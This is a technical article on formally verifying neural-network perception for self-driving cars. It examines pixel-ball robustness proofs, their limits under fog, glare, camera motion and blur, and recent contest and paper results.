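A search program chose the change to every pixel in these counterexamples to mislead the network, and random noise of the same size would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern. The counterexamples therefore do not imply that the networks would misread four signs out of five on the road. The report also shows that the network with the largest of the three input formats, 64 by 64 pixels, reads 96% of German test signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese signs of the types it knows. No result about these balls could have revealed this drop, because a Belgian photograph differs from a German one by more than a few grey levels.

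The result for YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, looks much better. α,β-CROWN proved 92% of the 72 instances. Branch and bound and related refinements account for much of this success. A deliberately simple entry that used CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without splitting or a graphics processor, proved only 8. The network had also been trained on adversarial examples, and its designers had replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. Ladner and colleagues do not state the epsilon, so readers cannot tell how large a disturbance these proofs cover. Certificates for larger YOLO detectors rely on random sampling instead.

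In the CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark, only two input quantities vary, rather than thousands of pixels. Four tools solved every instance, although the properties were often false. Verification becomes much easier when a few numbers describe the input set, which is encouraging for sets based on weather or movement. Luo, Ma and Han (2023), in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, found hardly any verification benchmarks for driving, particularly for object detection and segmentation, and proposed disturbing patches of the image as a more realistic alternative.

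VGG-16 has 138 million weights and takes images with 150,528 values, so the number of weights alone no longer rules out a proof. But its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. The total includes both, although a set in which one pixel varies is far easier to handle than a full ball, in which every pixel can vary.

The two vision transformers are much smaller, with about 70,000 weights each, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines information from all of them, an approach also common in modern driving systems. The benchmark allows changes of 1 grey level. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, but another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200.

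ACT's result needs confirmation because a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed on this benchmark, as the report itself warns. Under the contest's rules, a claimed proof counts unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most pictures for which an attack program could find one. On two other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner received one such penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up, received none, although its two developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

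The contest report also shows how often a verifier can prove the answer for ordinary test pictures. Its organisers ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per picture on networks trained to make verification easier. At an epsilon of 2 grey levels, the best network classified 84% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the verifier proved the answer for 66%. A network trained for 8 grey levels classified 57% correctly, and the verifier proved the answer for 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these pictures correctly, so a developer who wants proofs at 8 grey levels must accept many more errors on unchanged pictures.

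A vehicle's perception system is harder to verify than any of these networks. A car camera with one million pixels produces three million values per frame, about 370 times as many as the small YOLO network takes and 20 times as many as VGG-16. The system typically uses several cameras and earlier frames, and runs software that filters and tracks the detected boxes, whereas the YOLO benchmark covers only the network's raw output. Each proof also covers only slight changes to one picture. At 30 frames per second, one camera produces 108,000 pictures in an hour of driving. Checking them one after another would take 600 days if each took the 480 seconds that the traffic sign benchmark allows.

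### Why a larger epsilon does not help

Even with faster verifiers, the balls could not be enlarged until they contained bad weather, because balls around images that need different labels would overlap. Two balls of radius epsilon overlap if the images at their centres differ by at most twice epsilon at every pixel, since the image halfway between them then belongs to both. The network gives this shared image only one label, so it must be wrong somewhere in at least one of the balls, and no sound verifier can prove it correct on both.

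In the extreme case of the grey picture that all balls share at an epsilon of 0.5, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concludes that no classifier can do better than random guessing. Overlap begins at much smaller values, however. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four picture collections for the most similar pair of training images with different labels. In grey levels, they found:

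| Collection | Smallest difference | Epsilon must stay below | Typical epsilon in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 188 | 94 | 26 |
| Restricted ImageNet, photographs | 46 | 23 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 54 | 27 | 8 |
| SVHN, house numbers seen from the street | 24 | 12 | 8 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. SVHN, which contains house numbers, is the dataset most like traffic signs. Its limit of 12 grey levels is smaller than the 21 levels by which the thinnest fog changed the dark car in the earlier example.

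Yang and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion from the same measurements. If differently labelled images are always at least 2r apart, an accurate classifier that is robust up to r must exist. One such classifier gives each image the label of the nearest image in the collection. An image within r of a cat cannot be closer than r to any dog. In principle, then, accuracy and robustness do not conflict on these collections. Trained networks are still far from this limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 27 grey levels, but at 8 the contest's best network was proved robust on only about a third of the pictures.

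Collections of separate photographs are also a poor guide to how close driving scenes can be, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ strongly somewhere. The pairs that matter on the road show the same street with and without a pedestrian. If a pedestrian at night has a brightness of 0.05 and the road behind has 0.08, the two pictures differ by less than 8 grey levels everywhere, so their balls overlap at an epsilon of 4 grey levels. No detector can then be certified both to find the pedestrian throughout the first ball and to report an empty road throughout the second.

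The YOLO benchmark avoids this conflict only because its property permits false boxes. If a specification also forbids detecting pedestrians who aren't there, epsilon has to be less than half the contrast of the faintest pedestrian the car must detect.

### The case for certifying pixel balls

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) address these doubts in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where ℓp refers to the family of distance measures used to define pixel balls. They acknowledge that developers rarely use certified networks, and that critics call the ball both too small, because real attackers do not stay within it, and too large, because it assumes control over every pixel. They argue that robustness within the ball is a minimal requirement, because if an invisible change can flip a network's output, the network must be relying on something other than what a person would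 recognise as the object.

Allowing every pixel to change slightly is a reasonable minimum, because any realistic set of foggy images should also allow some camera noise and so should contain a small ball around each image. It is only a minimum, so a failed check is more informative than a passed one. A counterexample at 1 grey level reveals a real weakness, even if no camera is likely to record that exact image, but a proof at 1 grey level does not cover fog or glare.

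Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally define when two pictures look the same to a person. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker could fool that network too. This is a strong objection to any general definition of similarity. Driving needs something narrower, such as the effect of a given fog or camera movement, and these have at least approximate formulas. Mangal and colleagues point out that the methods for pixel balls carry over to rotations, with limits on the angle instead of the pixels. This may be the best practical reason to keep working on those methods.

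Proofs about test pictures can also give a lower bound on the network's accuracy on new ones. The verified robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network provably classifies correctly even if every pixel changes by up to epsilon. If differently labelled pictures are at least two epsilons apart and changes of up to epsilon never alter a picture's true label, no such change can reduce the network's accuracy below this share. When the share is measured on 10,000 test pictures, a standard statistical inequality shows with 95% confidence that it is within 1.4 percentage points of the share for all pictures from the same source. Testing against known attacks gives no such lower bound, because a stronger attack may appear later. But the bound applies only to new pictures from the same source as the test pictures, each with a change of at most epsilon, so a bound measured on clear days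 does not apply to fog.

Most of the contest's tools analyse networks that have already been trained. Mangal and colleagues consider this approach less promising because deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They prefer to train networks so that a simple check is enough. Suppose the highest class score exceeds the next by Δ, and an input change of size r can alter this lead by at most K times r. Then no change smaller than Δ/K can alter the label. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and K is 10, the label is safe from any change smaller than 0.02. The check takes almost no time because K is a property of the network that engineers can calculate in advance.

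The meaning of such a number depends on how one measures the change. Many of these certificates use straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Mangal and colleagues illustrate the field's recent progress with a limit of 36/255. Raising all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by one grey level is a change of 55/255, so a certificate with a limit of 36/255 does not cover even the slightest uniform brightening.

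The check must also be implemented correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three flaws in a program by Leino and colleagues that uses this method. Two were programming errors, and the third came from rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. Exploiting an error in the calculation of K made the program certify a network as robust on 8,682 test inputs for which adversarial examples were then found. The paper also presents a replacement program, which is itself proved correct.

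A fast check could run on every camera frame during driving, and the system could withhold any answer that fails it. A car at 100 km/h would still have to steer, so it would need another sensor or a safe way to slow down. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker could make the check fail on purpose. A more serious problem in bad weather is that the check shows only that the answer is the same for all nearby images, so a wrong answer can pass. For example, a network might miss a car in thick fog and also miss it in every nearby image.

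### Epsilon as a limit on sensor error

The contract that Cheng and colleagues proposed between network and sensor designers requires the error limit to hold for every scene, so proofs around selected test pictures are not enough. They therefore searched all possible inputs at once, excluding only those on which the network was not confident. This worked for very small networks. The largest had 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, and chose between actions such as changing lane and braking in a simple highway game. The search for that network took 37 minutes on 360 parallel threads.

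The guarantee in these experiments was also weaker than a driving system would need. It allowed one other answer to score at least as high as the original. A network that should output "stay in lane" could therefore output "change lane" without violating the guarantee. The definition permits a stricter setting, but the experiments did not use it.

Even with a strict guarantee for a full-size network, the contract would fail in fog. The largest limit in the traffic sign benchmark is 15 grey levels. By the fog formula, the dark car at 50 m stays within this limit only if visibility is better than about 1.45 km, which is too clear to count as fog. For the same car at 100 m, visibility would have to exceed 2.9 km. A better camera cannot solve this problem, because the fog changes the light before it reaches the lens.

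If glare saturates a pixel that would otherwise have a brightness of 0.2, the pixel changes by 204 grey levels, and one such pixel is enough to break a limit on how much any pixel may change. Glare is partly the sensor designer's responsibility, since much of it arises inside the lens and a hood or a better coating can reduce it.

Cheng and colleagues limit the sum of all the changes, which creates a different problem. In a picture with 8,112 values, glare that saturates 1% of them, raising each from 0.2 to 1, produces a total change of about 65. Noise of 2 grey levels on every value produces a total of about 64. The contract treats the two as almost the same, although the glare could completely hide a distant pedestrian and the noise would barely be visible.

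The contract does suit electronic errors with a known maximum. Rounding to whole grey levels changes a value by at most half a level, and a manufacturer can specify how far the amplification may drift with temperature. For weather, the limit would have to apply to a physical quantity such as visibility. The network's designers could, for instance, prove that it detects objects correctly in any fog with visibility above 200 m, and the vehicle would have to recognise when visibility fell below that. Such a proof needs an input set in which one number changes thousands of pixels together. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not generally cover even simple changes of this kind, such as scaling or rotating the image.

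## Proofs over camera movement, blur and changes of lighting

A formula can turn a single physical quantity, such as the angle of a camera, into a value for every pixel. Let κ be that quantity and g(x₀, κ) the picture that the formula makes from a recorded picture x₀. If κ can lie anywhere between a and b, the input set is

S = { g(x₀, κ) : a ≤ κ ≤ b }

As with the fog formula, S is then a single curve of images rather than a ball. How well this curve matches real road images depends on the formula and on the range from a to b.

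### From one angle to bounds on every pixel

To rotate an image about its centre by an angle κ, a program turns each pixel's position back by κ and looks up the brightness at that spot in the original image. The spot usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest values. As κ grows, the spot moves through the image, and the pixel's value follows a curve that is steep wherever the spot crosses the edge of an object.

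Verifiers work best with straight lines. Some early methods bounded every sine, product and maximum in the formula separately, which gave loose results. DeepG (2019) encloses the whole curve between two lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues explain DeepG's steps and present a faster version in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026).

The program calculates the pixel's value at a few sample angles, then fits one line just below the samples and another just above. Between the samples, the pixel's value may fall outside these lines. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.30 at 0, 0.5 and 1 degree, the upper line is flat at 0.30, but a thin lane marking might cross the pixel at 0.25 degrees and raise its value above that line.

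To allow for this, the program needs a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the value can change with the angle. If neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.2 and the spot moves by at most 4 pixels per degree, the value changes by at most 0.8 per degree. Between samples half a degree apart, it can rise for at most a quarter of a degree before it has to fall back, so it stays below 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.50. The program therefore raises the upper line to 0.50 and lowers the other line in the same way. The lines now enclose the curve at every angle, so the bounds are sound. Samples every 0.1 degrees would reduce the margin from 0.20 to 0.04.

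Sharp, detailed images need many more samples. When a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns left or right, points near the centre of the image move by about 17.5 pixels per degree. If neighbouring pixels differ by 0.5, L is about 8.7 per degree, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 440 samples per degree for each pixel.

The verifier then treats κ as the only input and bounds each pixel between two linear functions of κ. This preserves much of the connection between pixels. When an edge moves across the picture, one pixel may brighten while its neighbour darkens, whereas a separate range for each pixel would allow both to be bright at once. The MetaRoom benchmark in the VNN-COMP contest uses separate ranges. Ladner and colleagues describe how it projects a dense 3D point cloud of a room from camera positions within a tiny range, then gives the verifier the lower and upper bound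 of each pixel in a 32 by 56 picture. The point cloud accounts for depth, but the bounds also allow many pictures that no camera position would produce.

Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces makes the lines fit better. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of MNIST handwritten digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way using 6-degree pieces, and 98% using 1-degree pieces. The 98% included every digit the network classified correctly without rotation. Their version took 0.4 seconds per digit, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they certified 65% for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, out of the 74% that the network classified correctly. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection, they certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees, with a network not specially trained for rotation.

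Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify runway detection, but these results concern classifiers, which should give the same label however the image is rotated. A detector's boxes should move with the objects, so its P must also change with κ.

### A camera turning in front of a flat scene

Rotating a picture has the same effect as rolling the camera about its viewing direction, but most other camera movements also change the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to all six basic movements (three rotations and three shifts). It assumes that the visible scene is flat, like a traffic sign, a road marking or a runway, that the lens distortion is known, and that nothing blocks the camera's view of the surface.

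Under these assumptions, one formula relates any two views of the surface. Such a mapping, a homography, keeps straight lines straight and includes a division by depth, which makes distant parts smaller. For yaw, a turn to the left or right by the angle ψ, the formula for columns is

u₀ = f · (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

Here f is the focal length in pixels, u is a pixel's column in the new picture, counted from the centre, and u₀ is the column in the recorded picture that supplies its value. If f is 1,000 and ψ is 1 degree, the central pixel takes its value from 17.5 pixels to the side. A pixel 500 columns from the centre takes its value from 22 pixels further out, because the change of perspective is stronger there.

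A Lipschitz constant exists only if the looked-up position moves at a bounded speed. The speed becomes infinite where the denominator is zero, but in the experiments this happened only at 72 degrees or more, far outside the tested ranges. Within the range, the sideways speed is greatest at one of the two ends or at one other angle given by a simple formula, so the program has to check at most three angles to find it. The program multiplies this speed by the steepest brightness change, adds an allowance for the slope of the fitted lines, and shifts the lines outwards accordingly.

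If the constant L is too small, the shifted lines can still cross the true curve, and a proof based on them may be false. The corrections that Durand and colleagues list from April 2026 include one to the code for L, which was missing a term for the slope of the lines.

Durand and colleagues passed the bounds to VENUS, a verifier that can search the whole region between the lines given enough time. They used 100 pictures from each collection and networks from the VNN-COMP contest. The table gives the share of pictures they certified for each movement on its own.

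| Movement | Range | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward shift | 0–1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways shift | 0–1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical shift | 0–1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The zeros for traffic signs do not show that the network misreads every sign when the camera moves, because VENUS ran out of time on 178 of the 600 checks. Even a counterexample from VENUS may be a picture that no camera angle produces, since each pixel can take any value between its lines. Running the network on pictures transformed by many specific angles would show which failures are real. The network also comes from the traffic sign benchmark on which no tool in the 2026 contest proved robustness over even a small pixel ball, so the zeros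 are better evidence that this network is weak and hard to verify than that camera movement is dangerous.

A larger range includes all the pictures of a smaller one, so the certified share can only fall as the range grows. For yaw on MNIST, it fell from 76% at 1 degree to 41% at 4 degrees and 0% at 10. The critical angle of 72 degrees implies a field of view of no more than about 36 degrees, so a turn of 10 degrees moves more than a quarter of the picture out of view. The program fills the gap with black. Some digits may then be unreadable, but the bounds also loosen as the range grows. The results of Cohen and colleagues suggest that splitting the 10 degrees into smaller pieces would recover some certificates.

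Nobody measured these ranges on a vehicle. The digit images have no associated camera, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that made the angles look reasonable. The ranges also extend in only one direction from the recorded position, although a loose camera can turn either way. A manufacturer could replace them with ranges based on mounting tolerances and measurements of how far a camera moves on a rough road.

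The tests of sideways shifts also use the wrong formula for traffic signs. It shears the picture, which is correct for markings on flat ground seen by a level camera, but an upright sign facing the camera would slide across the picture without shearing. The traffic sign tests therefore model a sign painted on the road. The general formula covers upright surfaces too, so this flaw in the chosen test could be corrected.

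Durand and colleagues also trained a classifier to indicate to a pilot whether a runway is visible, using pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They certified only 16% of the test pictures for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The training pictures had included copies rotated by up to 10 degrees, so training on rotated examples evidently does not make a network easy to certify. They verified only pictures that the classifier had classified correctly. On unmoved pictures, it missed 26 of 187 visible runways.

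The 10 cm figure is hard to apply to a landing because the effect of a shift depends on the camera's height. A sideways shift of 10 cm moves a point at the bottom edge of such a picture by about one pixel when the camera is 1.5 m above the ground, but by less than a fiftieth of a pixel at 100 m. Readers need to know the height used in the calculation to interpret the 16%.

### Depth, moving rows and the correct answer

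Road scenes are rarely flat, so when a camera moves sideways, near objects shift further in the picture than distant ones, an effect called parallax. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a movement of 1 m, an object 10 m away shifts by 100 pixels and one 50 m away by 20. The movement also uncovers things that nearer objects had hidden. The recorded picture does not contain these things, so no formula can compute them from it alone. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2023) instead uses random sampling to certify classifiers against camera movement.

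If the camera turns exactly about its own centre, there is no parallax and the yaw formula holds for scenes of any depth. In a car, however, the camera usually sits well ahead of the point about which the car turns. If it sits 2 m ahead, each degree of turn also shifts it sideways by 3.5 cm, which matters for nearby objects.

The formula also holds only if the camera records the whole picture at one instant. Many cameras read out their rows one after another (a rolling shutter). If a car turns at 20 degrees per second and the readout takes a thirtieth of a second, the camera turns 0.67 degrees between the first row and the last. With the same focal length, a vertical pole then leans by about 12 pixels from top to bottom, which no single value of ψ can reproduce.

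Real movements also occur together, while the table covers each one separately. For example, a braking car tips forward and lowers its camera while it keeps moving. Splitting each of the six ranges into ten pieces would give a million combinations. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) varies all six offsets of a robot's camera at once, but checks random samples of the combinations.

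Even an input set that contains exactly the right pictures doesn't determine the property P that a steering network should satisfy. If the camera has turned by 1 degree on its mount, the car should steer as before, but if the whole car has turned by 1 degree, it should steer back. The pictures can be almost identical in both cases, so the specification has to state which case it covers, and the network may need another sensor to distinguish the two.

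### Blur from a moving camera

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The table of weights is called a kernel, and for motion blur the weights lie along the direction of movement. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* starts from known kernels for camera shake, box blur and sharpening, and varies their strength. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, write kernels of this type as a mixture, which for a single blur kernel is

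K(z) = (1 − z) · I + z · B

The operator I leaves the picture unchanged, B applies the full blur, and z ranges from 0 to 1. For a given picture, each pixel value changes linearly with z, so the verifier needs neither samples nor a Lipschitz constant, and the blur can be added to the network as an extra first layer.

If a bright line one pixel wide has a value of 1.0 on a road with a value of 0.2, a blur across five pixels lowers the line's value to (1.0 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.36, a change of 163 grey levels. A single number, the blur length, therefore covers a change far larger than the radius of any ball in the traffic sign benchmark.

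The formula is convenient but does not reproduce shorter blurs realistically. At z = 0.5 it averages the sharp picture with the fully blurred one, like a double exposure, and the line has a value of 0.68. A real blur of about half the length, across three pixels, would give 0.47 and leave no sharp copy. A set meant to contain every shorter blur would need a kernel for each length.

A single kernel blurs the whole picture in the same way, but when a car drives forward, points near the edge of the picture move faster than those near the centre, and the blur spreads outwards. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes this radial blur, as well as rotational blur, in its tests of driving perception. Camera shake also need not follow a straight line. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) used up to 180,000 irregular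 kernels that fit within 128 by 128 pixels to train object detectors.

An input set can match a real sensor's output much more closely if the manufacturer supplies the formula for it. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes this for a wildfire detector. The manufacturer's function computes how a small hot target appears on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, given the target's position and intensity and a blur width that depends on manufacturing. The verifier could not handle this function directly, so a small neural network trained to approximate it became the first part of the verified system. The proof covers the approximation, whose error the developers consider negligible compared with sensor noise. The same approach could work for lens blur in driving cameras, but not for blur caused by the car's movement, which depends on speed and distance.

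In the dark, noise and blur often occur together. Duong and colleagues tested 300 cases of horizontal motion blur with a method built on α,β-CROWN. With blur alone, they proved 56% of the cases safe and found counterexamples for 24%. When they combined blur with independent changes to the pixels, the proved share fell to 25% at the weaker of two settings and 17% at the stronger, where 69% had counterexamples. With a wider family of kernels and no independent changes, they proved 45% safe. Proofs about separate effects therefore do not establish safety when the effects are combined. Letting more of the kernel vary also led to more timeouts. In another test of 300 cases, timeouts rose from 87 to 168 as the share of kernel weights that could vary grew from 20% to 100%.

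Training can make such proofs easier. In certified training, a program adjusts the network to improve the worst output that the bounds allow, instead of only the output on the unchanged picture. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) applies this to motion blur from a shaking camera. For rotations, the comparison by Cohen and colleagues suggests that training makes a large difference. A fast but loose method called FGV certified 63% of CIFAR-10 pictures for up to 10 degrees either way on a network trained for its proofs, but never more than 23% on a network of the same design with different training. The specially trained network was no less accurate on unrotated pictures.

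### Brightness and contrast

The usual formula for lighting multiplies every pixel by a contrast factor c and adds a brightness offset b:

p′ = c · p + b

Like the blur formula, the lighting formula is exactly linear for a given picture, so the bounds are easy to compute. Halving the exposure of a camera with a linear response corresponds to c = 0.5 and b = 0, which keeps objects in the same order of brightness.

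Increased exposure is harder to model because pixels can saturate. Multiplying by c = 1.5 turns values of 0.7 and 0.8 into 1.05 and 1.2, but the camera stores both as 1. Multiplication alone preserves the difference between them, so a proof based on it would cover an easier image than the one the camera records. Clipping values at 1 adds a piecewise linear step, like ReLU, which verifiers can already handle. Many cameras also apply a curve to the measured light before storing it, and the formula would have to include that curve.

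A single c and b cannot describe a sign half in the shadow of a bridge, or headlamps that light only the road ahead. They can describe fog only for objects at one distance, with c = t and b = A(1 − t) in the earlier fog formula. In a whole street, t varies with distance, so the method of sampled lines is more suitable. For the dark car at 50 m, the pixel value changes by at most 50 × 0.6 = 30 per unit of β. Covering the range from clear air to 100 m visibility with a margin of 0.01 would take about 45 samples. The method requires the distance to every pixel, and it does not show whether the formula's fog affects a network as real fog does.

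### From uncertain pictures to future positions

Each of these proofs covers a single picture, but a steering error changes the next one. Estornell and colleagues account for this by starting with a range of possible states, such as an arm at an angle between 45 and 50 degrees, and computing bounds on every picture the camera might record. They use these to bound the network's command, then apply a model of the system's motion to get a range of next states. Repeating the calculation gives a set that contains every state the system can reach, if the models are correct.

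Their method moves each object in the picture separately. Every object has a mask α that is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere, with values in between at its edges. Each pixel is then

α · object + (1 − α) · background

Additional objects go on top in the same way, so a near object can hide a far one, which the flat-scene formula does not allow. However, the program needs data on what lies behind each object. A simulator can supply this, but a recording of a street does not show what is behind a parked van.

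Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks, none involving a vehicle: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and a two-part swinging arm. Their definition includes the formula for brightness and contrast, but they tested only movement. Bounding colour images of 100 by 100 pixels took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the task, and the sets remained useful for several time steps.

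The bounds become looser with every step because each calculation starts from the slightly oversized result of the last. If the excess made a range 10% wider at each step, the range would be 17 times as wide after 30 steps, which is one second of driving at 30 frames per second. The computed set could then include a collision even though the system is safe. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are pessimistic and consider their method suited to simulation, where the true state and the separate objects are available. A real car would need further guarantees about the difference between the simulator and the road.

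## Proofs over simulated and generated images

No short formula turns an image of a street at noon into one of the same street at dusk, because shadows move, colours shift and headlamps come on in ways that depend on the shape of the scene. But a simulator can render both images, and a neural network can learn to generate them from examples. Researchers have built input sets by blending rendered images, or by placing the generative network in front of the network under test and verifying the two together.

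### Blending two pictures of the same place

Ghalan and colleagues rendered positions along a route twice in CARLA, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They defined every strength of the disturbance as a mixture of the two pictures:

x(s) = clear + s · (condition − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The image is the clear picture at s = 0 and the fully disturbed one at s = 1. In between, each pixel's value changes linearly with s. The verifier therefore has only one unknown, s, at each pixel, even where the two pictures differ by 200 grey levels.

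Ghalan and colleagues used a simulator, CARLA, because both pictures have to show exactly the same view. The matched street photographs in ACDC come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene differ as well as the weather. The researchers also dropped rain, because CARLA draws it partly at random and two fixed pictures cannot represent that randomness.

They trained four small steering networks, two for a highway loop and two for an urban arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, the "clear-trained" network learned from clear pictures only, and the "mixed-trained" network from clear, fog, night and low-sun pictures. Large networks take a lot of computation to verify, so they trained each small network to imitate a larger, unverified one. The small networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons each. They control only the steering, while an ordinary controller holds the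 speed at 20 mph. The low-sun pictures are dark, without glare, because the terrain puts the whole road in shadow. On the arterial, low sun was a stronger disturbance than night, when the car's headlamps light the road.

The verifier checks one position about every 14 m. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces, bounds the steering on each piece with CROWN, and subtracts the steering that the same network outputs for the clear picture, which leaves the deviation caused by the disturbance. Ghalan and colleagues average the deviations over the whole route and certify the network if the average cannot exceed a steering tolerance. This tolerance is derived from the lane width and assumes that an error lasts 1.85 seconds. They first used the worst single position, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly, because a brief error hardly moves the car.

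### Verdicts and simulated drives

The table gives the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in the simulated drives and the verifier's verdict. A car leaves its lane at about 0.67 m from the centre. The clear column has no verdicts because the method measures every deviation relative to the clear image, so a certificate for that image would be trivial.

| Road and network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
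|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

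The verdict matches the drive in 10 of the 12 cases. The clear-trained network's average deviation on the arterial was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it in both conditions. The deviation was larger at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases, and that this explains why the car left its lane on every lap.

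The explanation does not fit the drives. Every lap was driven at full strength, not at 0.41 or 0.60, and the average deviation at full strength was within the tolerance. The clear-trained network on the highway also left its lane in low sun, although its average deviation stayed within the tolerance at every strength. So in three of the five cases in which a car left its lane, the condition it was driving in would have met the criterion. The verifier rejected all three because of other images in the set.

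Averaging over the whole route is a likely cause. On the arterial, the average covers 133 positions over about 1.9 km, but by the paper's calculation an error can push the car out of its lane in only 1.85 seconds, or about 17 m. If the steering were wrong by ten times the tolerance at seven positions in a row and perfect elsewhere, the average would be about half the tolerance. Errors to the left in one bend can also cancel errors to the right in another. An average over a couple of seconds would fit the derivation better, but it would need more closely spaced positions.

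The fog result is also very close to the limit. The tolerance depends on the square of the 1.85-second constant, which was fitted on the highway, and lowering it to 1.84 seconds would bring 1.01 back to about 1. The highway verdicts, by contrast, hold over a 1.7-fold range of the constant.

The two mismatches in the table are the mixed-trained network in fog and at night on the arterial. It drove cleanly in both, and no single strength pushed its average past the tolerance. But the proof allows the strength to vary from position to position. With the worst choice at each of the 133 positions, the average reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths that exceed the tolerance, so these refusals are not due to loose bounds.

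Such sequences are unlikely on a road. Fog can be patchy, but it does not thicken and thin every 14 m in whatever pattern keeps pushing the steering to the same side. Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving. Nearly all of these are just as irrelevant to driving, so a smaller set would be more useful, such as one that limits how quickly the strength can change along the road.

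Certification was also a poor predictor of how much lane margin the car had left. On the arterial road, the certified low-sun case used up the entire margin, while the night case, which was refused certification, used less than half of it. The proof limits how far a disturbance changes the steering, so a network that already steers badly in clear conditions can pass.

The arterial is straighter overall than the highway, but its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more mixed networks for the arterial, and none passed a somewhat stricter driving test. A design domain that specifies only "fog at 20 mph" is therefore too coarse for a certificate to carry over from one road to another.

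### Half-strength fog is not thinner fog

A blend of two realistic pictures need not be realistic. For fog, the earlier formula I = Jt + A(1 − t), in which t is the fraction of light that gets through, makes this easy to check. Blending the clear brightness J with the foggy brightness I gives

x(s) = J + s · [Jt + A(1 − t) − J] = J · [1 − s(1 − t)] + A · s(1 − t)

This has the same form as the fog formula, with t replaced by 1 − s(1 − t). In real fog, t = exp(−βd) at distance d, so the density that would produce the blended value at that distance is

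β′ = −ln[1 − s(1 − exp(−βd))] / d

For a single uniform fog, β′ would have to be the same at every distance. With β = 0.03 per metre and s = 0.5, it is not:

| Distance | Light getting through, full fog | Light getting through, half-strength blend | Implied density per metre | Implied visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.014 | 216 m |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.010 | 305 m |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.006 | 465 m |

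In the half-strength blend, the nearby road looks as it would in fog with about 200 m of visibility, but a car 100 m away has twice the contrast it would have in that fog. The blend preserves at least half of an object's contrast at any distance, whereas real fog hides objects that are far enough away. A proof that a network detects distant pedestrians in blended fog would therefore cover images in which the pedestrians are easier to see than in real fog.

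The error is smaller for lane keeping, because the implied density falls only from 0.014 to 0.012 between 5 and 30 m, where much of the useful road surface lies. The strength of 0.41 at which the steering network did worst may therefore be close to some real fog over the near road. Rendering fog at several intermediate densities and driving through it would settle this, and Ghalan and colleagues plan to drive the intermediate cases.

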